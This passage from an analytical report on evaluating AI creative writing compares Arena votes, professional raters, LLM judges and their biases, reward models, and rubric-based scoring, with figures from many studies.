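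Arena replied that the real effect is small. It calculated that 50 private tests and 3,000 votes give a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible, since a rough calculation for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points. Arena also objected that the claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the amount of variation arbitrarily. Still, 11 points would have lifted either model with a score of 1,518 to first place in the November creative-writing ranking.

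New votes correct for luck, but not for a variant's fit to the voters' tastes. If one of 27 variants is chattier than the rest and voters enjoy chattiness, it will keep winning until their tastes change. Arena thinks it is good that private testing helps developers find their best models, but testing does this only if votes track the quality one cares about. Otherwise, testing many variants is an efficient way to find the one that best suits voters' tastes, which may not be the best model.

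The two sides also disagree about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To test whether this data helps, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judges the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena-like prompts, but only indirect evidence that human voters would like its answers more.

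Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to developers. Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena instead began marking the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any developer may still test several private variants, see the results without making them public and withdraw a variant during testing. Readers of the ranking therefore can't tell how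 many attempts preceded a high score. In a test against human writers, the developer should have to name one system in advance or disclose every version it tried.

### Slower reading by professional writers

One alternative to correcting hasty votes is to pay skilled people to read slowly. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of model output, did this for its Hemingway-bench ranking. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons. The prompts included everyday requests, such as bedtime stories and emails to landlords, and harder ones, such as imitations of 1950s Beat poetry. The writers gave each answer an overall score, rated it on eight qualities and explained their judgments.

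Surge says that Arena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose and polished formatting. It gives no data for this, but the concern is reasonable for longer work. At 250 words a minute, two 1,000-word stories take eight minutes to read, so someone who votes after ten seconds has seen little more than the openings. A voter who stops after the first paragraph would miss the kind of error Surge describes, in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Arena filters out users whose voting patterns look arbitrary, but this is unlikely to exclude hasty voters who consistently prefer polished openings.

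One of the published explanations shows how a careful reader judges style and substance together. The prompt asked for a story about moving from high school to college in the manner of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The judge counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of one answer and objected that they made little sense and slowed the story down. The judge also objected that the story continued until its narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Adjusting for the number of metaphors would have missed the first objection, because another story might use just as many and be better for it.

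The top three models on Hemingway-bench were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In Arena's November ranking for creative writing, Gemini 3 Pro was 14th, the higher of two Opus 4.5 entries was 27th and Gemini 3 Flash was 35th, with many newer models above them. Both rankings put all three above Llama 4 Maverick, but Gemini 3 Flash, the professional writers' favourite, came last of the three on Arena. The prompts and possibly the model settings differed, so this doesn't show that slow reading caused the difference in rankings. The difference resembles what Jha found with crowdworkers and experts, whose rankings are most likely to differ when models are close.

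Surge has a commercial reason to argue that quick public votes are inadequate. Its judges came from its own platform, where they had earned high scores for writing and evaluation. If Surge's standards determined those scores, the judges may share its taste. Surge's examples also compare the judges' choices with an automated grader's, not with those of casual voters who read the same pairs.

Independent evidence that expertise matters includes the split between MFA-trained and general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The effect of reading time is harder to isolate, because professional writers on Hemingway-bench differ from Arena's visitors in training, pay and prompts as well as in speed. A tester could separate the effects of expertise and reading time by giving the same pairs of stories to writers and ordinary readers, and randomly assigning half of each group to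 vote after 20 seconds and the other half to finish both stories first. Each of the four resulting groups would need about 525 independent votes to give a 90% chance of detecting a change from 55% to 45% in the share choosing the system's stories. If ordinary readers who finished the stories voted like the writers, the tester could pay ordinary readers to take their time.

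## Using language models as judges

Having skilled people read whole stories is slow and expensive, so many testers have a language model judge them instead. Since July 2026, Arena has published automatic scores for new models while it waits for human votes to accumulate. Such scores can replace readers' votes only if the judging model's choices match the readers', and for fiction the match is often poor.

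### From two texts to a verdict

To use an LLM judge, the tester shows an ordinary model two texts, labelled A and B, and asks which is better written, then asks again with the texts in the opposite order. If the judge picks the same text both times, that text wins. Otherwise the tester counts a tie. The wording of the instruction affects the answer, so *LitBench* tested several versions on 500 pairs of stories and kept the most accurate.

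The tester can instead train a reward model on pairs that people have already compared. The model gives each text a score, *r*, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model scores the text that people chose one point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that text one point below, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the human choices. A reward model of this kind scores each text separately, so the order of the texts can't affect the result.

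Either kind of judge needs to be checked against human choices that were not used to train it or choose its instruction. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) checked five LLM judges against 4,000 votes from Arena and found a median kappa of only 0.22 between judge and voter. This makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because of how the researchers handled ties. They excluded tied votes, but if a judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, they recorded it as a tie, which always counted as a disagreement.

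Han and Kim also used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking of nine models with the voters' ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Tau was 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two cheap models that matched the voters better than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did. As Han and Kim point out, this shows that the cheap models' preferences are closer to those of Arena's voters, not that their verdicts are more correct.

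### Position, length, polish and self-preference

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Google's guidance for auditing LLM judges, which warns that they may favour longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar or formatting, and score related models more highly. Recent measurements of these biases vary widely between judges.

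*BayesJudge* (2026) tested for position bias by swapping the order of paired summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no such bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the bias, but if a judge always picks the second text, every pair will come out as a tie, so testers should report the number of ties.

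Judge models differ in both the size and direction of their length bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong length bias in cheap models but none in the most capable ones. Testers usually correct for length by comparing texts of similar length or by including length in the rating formula, as Arena does. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* argues that a judge's comparisons alone, like human votes, can't show whether longer answers win because of their length or because they are better. A more direct test is to pad a text with sentences that add nothing and see whether the judge prefers the padded version.

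Presentation had the largest effect in Soumik's experiments. The judges' bias towards a style, usually formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias never exceeded 0.04 on the same scale. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a study in which GPT-4o often changed its verdict after researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. The usual correction is to strip the formatting from both texts or to tell the judge to ignore it. One combination of corrections raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with Soumik's reference labels by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

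A tester can't remove the polish from fiction, because it is in the sentences themselves. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which a language model compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux with its own version of the scene. Ernaux describes a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours and her resentment at being treated with contempt. The model's narrator explains that this was when "social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own paragraph, praised its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal.

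Judges may favour their own model's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's answers to medical questions, even when those answers ranked among the weakest. But a judge may also score its own answers highly because they are good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own work an average score of 5.78 and other models' work 4.92, while Grok 4.3 scored its own work lower than other models' work. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

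*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test of self-preference for questions with right answers. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by a similarly capable model. Stories have no wrong answers in this sense, so researchers have to rely on human ratings or compare several judges on the same stories. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

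The simplest correction for self-preference is to use a judge from a different developer. This may not be enough, because *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour "student" models trained with the help of a model related to the judge. Testers can also disguise who wrote the text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but removing the differences in style more completely brought it back. Judges from every developer may also prefer machine prose, which would bias a contest with human writers.

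### Training on Reddit votes

*LitBench* uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs from before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 later pairs.

They kept only stories with at least ten votes and pairs in which the vote totals differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the more recently posted story, because an older story has had longer to collect votes. The winner was still longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer story won half the time. These rules mattered more than the amount of data. Dropping either the posting-date rule or the length balancing left several times as many training pairs, but a small reward model's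 accuracy levelled off at 65% without the date rule and 70% without the balancing. In the second case, the model mostly chose the longer story.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes on 73% of test pairs. Small models without special training agreed on 56% to 60%. The best trained reward models reached 78%, including one built on a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. With 2,480 test pairs, their five-point lead over Claude is too large to be luck. Surprisingly, accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing.

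They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each of 40 prompts. The crowdworkers chose the high-scoring story 57% of the time and the low-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance. Since the pairs came from opposite ends of the reward model's ranking, 57% is a modest success. But it isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because a Reddit score combines many readers' votes, while the 57% is based on individual choices, which are noisier.

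Unlike a rater making a pairwise comparison, someone who votes for a story on Reddit may not have read the other one, and may be voting out of friendliness or because the premise is funny. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. They also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A judge that predicts these votes well has learned which short stories please this audience. Nearly all the stories are by amateurs, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the judge could compare a system's stories with those of a great short-story writer.

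### Training on professional edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on professional edits of AI prose. In an earlier project, expert writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs, for example by cutting clichés and redundant explanations. Each paragraph had a score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers assumed the edited version was better and used 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs for training.

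They tested the models on 4,729 judgments from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the best reward model, the AI detector Pangram and an untrained GPT-4o picked the preferred text. Pangram's pick is the text it scores as less likely to be AI-written.

| Texts compared | Reward model | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and AI text | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
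| AI paragraphs, some edited by experts | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Two human texts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| AI answers with votes from Arena | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

The human text always wins in the first dataset, which is why Pangram gets a perfect score. The reward model may also have succeeded there by recognising AI prose, so its average of 74.3% may overstate how well it judges quality. Over the other four datasets it averages 68%, against 56% for Pangram. It also does better than chance when both texts are by people, so it has evidently learned more than how to detect AI prose. It does no better than chance on Arena votes, which fits the earlier evidence that experts and the public prefer different writing.

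GPT-4o chose the AI text over the human text more than 92% of the time. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 picked the human text in 67.7% of those pairs, so the preference isn't common to all models. A tester who used GPT-4o to compare AI stories with human ones would still have found the AI stories far better, regardless of what readers thought.

For the expert validation, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models trained to edit then produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward score, with three writers judging each set. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft.

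The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A tester can therefore use the score gap to judge roughly how far to trust the model's preference. But AI wrote every text in this experiment, so the result shows that the reward model can choose among AI texts, not that it can tell whether one of them is better than the best human writing.

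The researchers tried to extend the scale to excellent human prose. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave the award-winning authors' excerpts a median score of 8.9. Text that language models wrote from a short prompt received medians between 4.8 and 6.6. This is weak evidence that the award-winning authors wrote better, because the researchers had trained the model to score prose like those authors' highly. The scale also ends at 10, so the retrained model couldn't have scored any text higher than the researchers had scored those 100 paragraphs.

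### Why two studies of originality disagree

A judge might match readers' overall preferences without recognising what they find original. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five recent models. The raters scored creativity and ten related qualities from 1 to 5 without being told who had written each story.

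On the human stories, Llama's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with the participants' scores (tau = 0.01). Tau was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the richness of detail in a story. Llama also gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5 for creativity, while the participants gave them an average of 3.27, close to the 3.16 they gave the human stories.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, reached a more favourable result. They had 26 professional writers read passages closely and mark which phrases were original and which did not fit their context. They found that rare wording is a poor sign of creativity. In about 91% of their ratings of the rarest phrases, the writers did not judge the phrase creative. GPT-5, for example, had someone say a blessing "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is unusual but didn't fit the passage.

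They then showed GPT-5 a few of the writers' judgments and had it find original phrases in new passages. Its choices scored 41 out of 100 for agreement with the writers' choices, compared with 10 for random phrases. GPT-5 was much worse at finding phrases that did not fit, scoring about 14.

Next, the researchers used GPT-5 to assess pairs of passages in which an MFA writer and a language model had imitated the same famous author. Experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more original phrases per word, with an odds ratio of 1.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.1, so the effect could be small. GPT-5's count of ill-fitting phrases did not help predict the experts' choices. Because each pair had one human and one machine passage, the count of original phrases may have predicted those choices partly by distinguishing human from machine writing.

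The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. If the odds ratio refers to a difference of one standard deviation, as it probably does, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. A tau of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Llama's creativity scores therefore correlated with readers' judgments about as well as GPT-5's phrase counts did with experts' judgments, and neither correlation was strong. But Llama's scores for surprise and novelty agreed with readers much less.

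Some of that failure probably comes from the scoring method. Llama's average score for surprise in human stories was 4.77 out of 5, which left little room to rank one story above another. Finding particular phrases and comparing two counts avoids this problem. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than Llama, and it had examples of what experts considered original. The studies also tested different things. An original metaphor is visible in one sentence, but whether an ending is surprising depends on what the whole story led the reader to expect.

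The human ratings also differed. Tutone and colleagues had only about 2.2 ratings per story. If a single rating were as reliable as a grade from one of Diederich's readers (0.31), an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.5, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at no more than about 0.7. Most participants were native Italian speakers who could choose to read translations, and Gemini had translated the human stories. To find out which difference matters most, a tester could have GPT-5 count original phrases in Tutone's stories and have Llama score the imitations of famous authors.

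### Judges that agree with each other

Several models that give the same verdict may not be equivalent to a panel of independent readers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested how far agreement among models reflects agreement with people, using 120 web documents on which readers had highlighted sentences for their own purposes. Each of 18 models ranked the sentences in every document by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

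Two selections can overlap simply because both favour long sentences near the beginning. The researchers therefore calculated

excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences selected

In a typical document, each reader and each model selected 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 selections in common, only 0.6 more than expected if each selected sentence were randomly replaced with one of similar length and position. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than expected.

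Those two models are unusually alike. The median pair of models had an excess agreement of 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 0.047, but the difference could be due to chance. Models from 2026 agreed with readers more than models from 2024 did, but they also agreed much more with each other.

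Part of the gap comes from the method. The models supplied their top choices, but when a reader had marked too many sentences, the researchers had to pick from them at random. Sampling GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 the same way halved their lead over the readers. The models also all received the same instruction, while the readers received none. Changing the stated goal from choosing important sentences to predicting readers' highlights substantially reduced a model's agreement with itself.

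This experiment is only indirect evidence about judging quality. People highlight sentences they want to remember or quote, and a badly written sentence can contain the fact they need. The documents also weren't pairs of competing stories. But the experiment shows that models can agree with each other for reasons readers don't share, so a tester can't assume that readers would agree with a unanimous panel of models.

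Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such a panel is worth. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make mistakes on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

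9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not make the panel worth more than 2.6 votes. The best single model did about as well as the panel, or better. On a set of pairwise preferences, the nine models were again worth about two votes. Kohli didn't test judgments of fiction, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena of cases where twelve models all chose the same answer. The human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The models may share a bias, but the result would be about the same if they were always right and voters chose the better answer only 60% of the time. To separate shared bias from careless voting, a tester would need several people to judge the same pairs.

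### The limit of checking judges against people

Suppose a panel of readers picks the better of two stories in 85 of 100 pairs. A judge that is always right would agree with the panel on 85 pairs. A judge that copied the panel, including its 15 mistakes, would agree on all 100 and score higher. A third judge might also agree on 85 pairs, but share the panel's 15 mistakes and be wrong on the 15 pairs where it disagreed. It would be right on only 70 pairs, yet have the same agreement score as the judge that is always right.

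Agreement with people can't show that a judge detects more than they do, because the test counts every disagreement as the judge's error. Manheim's example of the radiologists shows the same problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that agreement rates can hide a judge's particular biases, so it also helps to look at which pairs the judge and the readers disagree about.

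A judge can still do better than the individual people it learned from. If their mistakes are mostly unrelated, training averages them out, and the judge may predict the majority's choice better than any one of them does. In the highlighting data, a reader's choices matched the combined choices of the other readers better than they matched another single reader's (0.050 against 0.036). A tester could also train a judge on ordinary readers' votes and check it against experts. If the judge agreed with the experts more often than the ordinary readers did, it would be better than those readers by the experts' standard. Neither result could show that the judge was better than the experts.

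To test whether a model judges writing better than experts do, a tester needs evidence that doesn't come from the experts' preferences. Planting flaws in a story provides some, because the tester knows which version is damaged even if every reader misses it. But finding the flaws doesn't show that a judge, whether human or model, would recognise a story that is better than the original.

Suppose readers split evenly between a system's stories and the best human ones, but a well-validated judge always prefers the system's. The judge may have found a merit that readers missed, or it may favor machine prose, as GPT-4o does. More verdicts from the same judge wouldn't show which explanation is right. But the developer could ask it to describe the merit and then test whether experienced readers can find it in new pairs of stories, as with the doctors and the hospital's leaflet.

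## Scoring writing by separate criteria

With a rubric, raters answer a list of narrow questions, and the tester adds up their answers. The hope is that raters will agree on these questions even when they disagree about overall quality. For example, two readers who disagree about which story is better may still agree that a character in one of them mentions a letter she hasn't yet read. The answers also show where a text lost points, which a vote for the better text doesn't.

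### Questions the text can settle

Some criteria concern facts about the text. A rater may not notice that a passage on page 90 contradicts an earlier one, but anyone who sees the two side by side can confirm it. Other criteria remain matters of judgment however closely the rater reads.

| Criterion | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Characters know only what they have had a chance to learn | The passage where a character uses the knowledge and the one where she acquires it |
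| The hospital's leaflet stays within 400 words | A word count |
| The leaflet states the risk correctly | The screening figures |
| The story avoids clichés | A search can show that a phrase is common, but raters must decide whether it is stale here |
| The narrator has a distinctive voice | Only raters' judgment |
| The ending is surprising | Only raters' judgment, which depends on what each of them expected |

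There is some evidence that raters agree more on criteria like consistency than on criteria like creativity. *Narrative-UFET* (2026) had pairs of annotators rate machine-written stories from two collections. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.89 and 0.78 for consistency, but 0.74 and 0.45 for creativity.

Narrower questions don't necessarily make raters agree more. In *CLIN* (2026), five raters scored short Persian literary texts, and the reliability of their average score was 0.49 for overall creativity. It was higher for elaboration (0.56) but lower for emotion (0.42) and originality (0.40). By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.40 for five raters implies about 0.12 for one. Raters can also agree on broad questions. In *ICLE++* (2026), annotators who had trained on example essays reached an agreement of 0.755 on overall quality and more than 0.6 on every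 separate trait.

In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.10 for language and 0.22 for quality of content. These figures understate how often the instructors agreed, because on several criteria more than 90% of the proposals got the same mark, which lowers chance-corrected measures, including kappa. Still, the instructors rarely agreed on which proposals should get a different mark.

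### Confirming a contradiction

*Finding Flawed Fictions* gives a formal definition of a continuity error: a statement that is true in a story, but that the story's other true statements imply is false. Suppose the first chapter says that Anna has never left her island, and in the fifth she remembers a winter in Paris. Both statements are errors by this definition because they conflict with each other, so the author has to decide which one to change. The conflict also depends on Paris not being on the island, which the story may never state.

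The researchers made such errors by having a language model rewrite a story as if a fact from its first act were false. They then joined the original first act to the rest of the rewritten story. At least three raters checked each result with the supposed error pointed out to them. A majority accepted about 70% of roughly 300 errors as real, so the raters evidently didn't accept an error just because it was pointed out.

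A model taking the test had to name a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicted, which makes its answer easy to check. A novel of 8,000 sentences contains about 32 million pairs of sentences, too many for any reader to compare, but reading one pair takes a few seconds. Sometimes the reader will need more context, for example if a later chapter reveals that the narrator was lying.

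### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) tries to cover most of what people admire in fiction with 14 pass-fail questions, called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Its four headings come from an older test of creative thinking that asks people, for example, to think of unusual uses for objects. Eight experts, including professors of creative writing, MFA students and a screenwriter, proposed 126 measures, which the researchers reduced to 14.

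| Heading | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | Does the ending feel earned, or is it abrupt? |
| Flexibility | 3 | Are the turns in the story both surprising and appropriate? |
| Originality | 3 | Is the story free of clichés? |
| Elaboration | 3 | Does the story have a subtext as well as a surface meaning? |

Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, by writers such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' averages ranged from 9% to 30%. The experts' agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41, and their total scores correlated at 0.69.

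A large gap between two groups of stories can produce figures like these by itself, though the researchers take them as support for the test. If the experts had answered at random, passing each *New Yorker* story with a probability of 85% and each model's story with a probability of 20%, their kappa across all 48 stories would still have been about 0.34, and their totals would have correlated at almost 0.9. The experts clearly agreed that the professionals wrote better than the models of 2023, but the published agreement is weak evidence that they could agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories was better. A claim to beat the best human writers needs that kind of agreement.

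The paper appeared at a conference in 2024, and its models are now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about current systems. The test also leaves little room to score above the *New Yorker* stories, which passed about 12 of the 14 questions on average. Passing two more questions wouldn't necessarily make a story better. One question is whether the story offers diverse perspectives, which a fine monologue may not do. The researchers acknowledge that a creative story need not pass all 14 questions.

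### Adding up the points

Once raters have answered the separate questions, somebody has to decide how much each answer counts. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean rubric with 16 criteria, which gives 40 points for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. Exchanging the weights for content and expression can reverse the order of two essays:

| | Content | Organisation | Expression | Total with 40/10/50 | Total with 50/10/40 |
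|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 74 | 77 |
| Essay B | 60% | 80% | 90% | 77 | 74 |

Raters who agree on every criterion can therefore still disagree about which essay is better. A system that writes polished sentences with thin ideas would score well under the Korean weights. The rubric also gives either ten points or none for creative content, so one yes-or-no judgment can outweigh several finer ones.

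*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) objects to adding points at all, because the parts of a story depend on each other. A character's psychology, for example, shapes which events make sense. A twist may be the best or worst thing in a story, depending on whether the characters make it believable, but a weighted sum gives it the same points for surprise either way. The researchers report that an elaborate tree of criteria they had tried failed for this kind of reason. A rubric can partly avoid the problem by combining qualities in one question, such as the Torrance test's question about whether turns are both surprising and appropriate. But the more qualities a question combines, the closer it comes to asking whether the story is good overall.

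### Rubrics and preferences on the same legal work

To test whether rubrics or pairwise comparisons detect quality better, researchers need texts whose order of quality comes from neither method. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such texts for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or summarising a contract's restrictions for a client. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to make each document "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, analytical depth and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the documents, each comparing them in pairs on some tasks and scoring them on others with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

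| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level document won (a tie counts as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pairwise comparison separated the levels much better and took less than half the time. Its rank correlation was very high because it pooled many lawyers' votes on each task. Pooling more rubric scores wouldn't help in the same way if the rubric left out what distinguished the documents.

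The researchers also compared the documents one criterion at a time, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. A likely reason is that many criteria reward particular content. If a criterion gives a point for mentioning a deadline, a careful analysis and a shallow one can both earn it. The instructions had varied depth and nuance, which such criteria may not measure. Total scores were widely spread, so near-full marks on every document can't explain the ties. When two documents scored differently on a criterion, the higher-level one more often did better. Yang and colleagues can't say whether the problem is with rubrics in general or with these particular rubrics.

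The intended order was also only approximately right. GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" document to the "good" one in 69 of 100 comparisons, so the lawyers may sometimes have been right to choose a lower-level document.

Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level document was also longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, after the researchers had replaced the weaker document with a version longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the midpoint, 57.0%, estimates how often the excellent document would win at equal length. The confidence interval runs from about 51% to 63%, which includes the rubric's 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because length may have raised the rubric's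 figure too, and because a longer legal analysis may really be better. But after accounting for length, the lawyers' preferences may have tracked quality hardly better than the rubrics did.

### Rankings made by dropping requirements

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks texts by how many requirements they should satisfy, which avoids the vague idea of an "excellent" text. Its test, WEval, starts with a writing request that contains five requirements about content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full request, then four versions with one, two, three and four requirements randomly removed. Answers to requests with more requirements should satisfy more of the original five, so the answers can be ranked without anybody judging them.

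People's rankings had a correlation of 0.957 with this one, which means that they put about 98% of the pairs in the expected order. The lawyers put 67% of theirs in the expected order. The texts and raters were different, but it makes sense that people can more easily tell whether an answer has three paragraphs and a closing question than which of two legal memos is better. A reward model that Ren and colleagues trained on texts made in the same way nearly matched the human raters, with a correlation of 0.946.

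The answers are ranked by how many of the requirements the model was given when it wrote each one. An answer may not satisfy more requirements than the one ranked below it, because a model can break a word limit it was given or happen to meet one it wasn't. The human results suggest that this rarely changes the order.

A higher rank also doesn't necessarily mean better writing. If a story is required to end every paragraph with a question, the model may write a better story without that requirement, but WEval would rank it lower. Following the brief matters a lot to the hospital, because a leaflet that leaves out the follow-up appointment has failed however well it reads. But a leaflet can meet all five requirements and still be hard to understand.

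### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each writing request. It proposed 15 to 20 criteria, merged them into five to eight, and described what a text must do to earn each score. The model in training saw the rubric before writing, and its reward was the share of possible points it earned. A criterion with eight described levels was worth up to 16 points and one with five levels only 10, so a criterion could count for more just because it had more levels.

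On WritingBench, a test with 1,000 requests, the smaller model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 after training, and the larger model's rose from 0.713 to 0.871. WritingBench has its own criteria, so the models hadn't just learned to satisfy the rubrics from training. But its scoring also uses a separate list of criteria for each request, so it rewards the same kind of writing as the training did. The trained models also received a rubric with every test request, and the original models didn't, so some of the gain may come from the extra instructions.

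Four experts then scored the texts without knowing which model had written them. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger. The experts were independent of the training rubrics but used WritingBench's criteria and scale, so they confirmed that the new texts meet those criteria better. Raters of the stories from Motwani and colleagues' training method simply chose the text they preferred, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

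The improvement over other writing models is also less certain in literature and art than the headline scores suggest. WritingBench's own judge scored the smaller new model at 0.84 in this category and a rival, LongWriter-Zero, at 0.79. But two of three other LLM judges rated LongWriter-Zero higher, and the third rated the two models almost equally.

### Criteria that models can convey to each other

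A rubric is useful only if its words convey the standard to whoever applies it. They may fail to do this because, as Cunningham's point about tacit knowledge suggests, people can apply standards they can't state. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models convey 1,270 criteria to one another, in fields such as fiction, humour, news and peer review.

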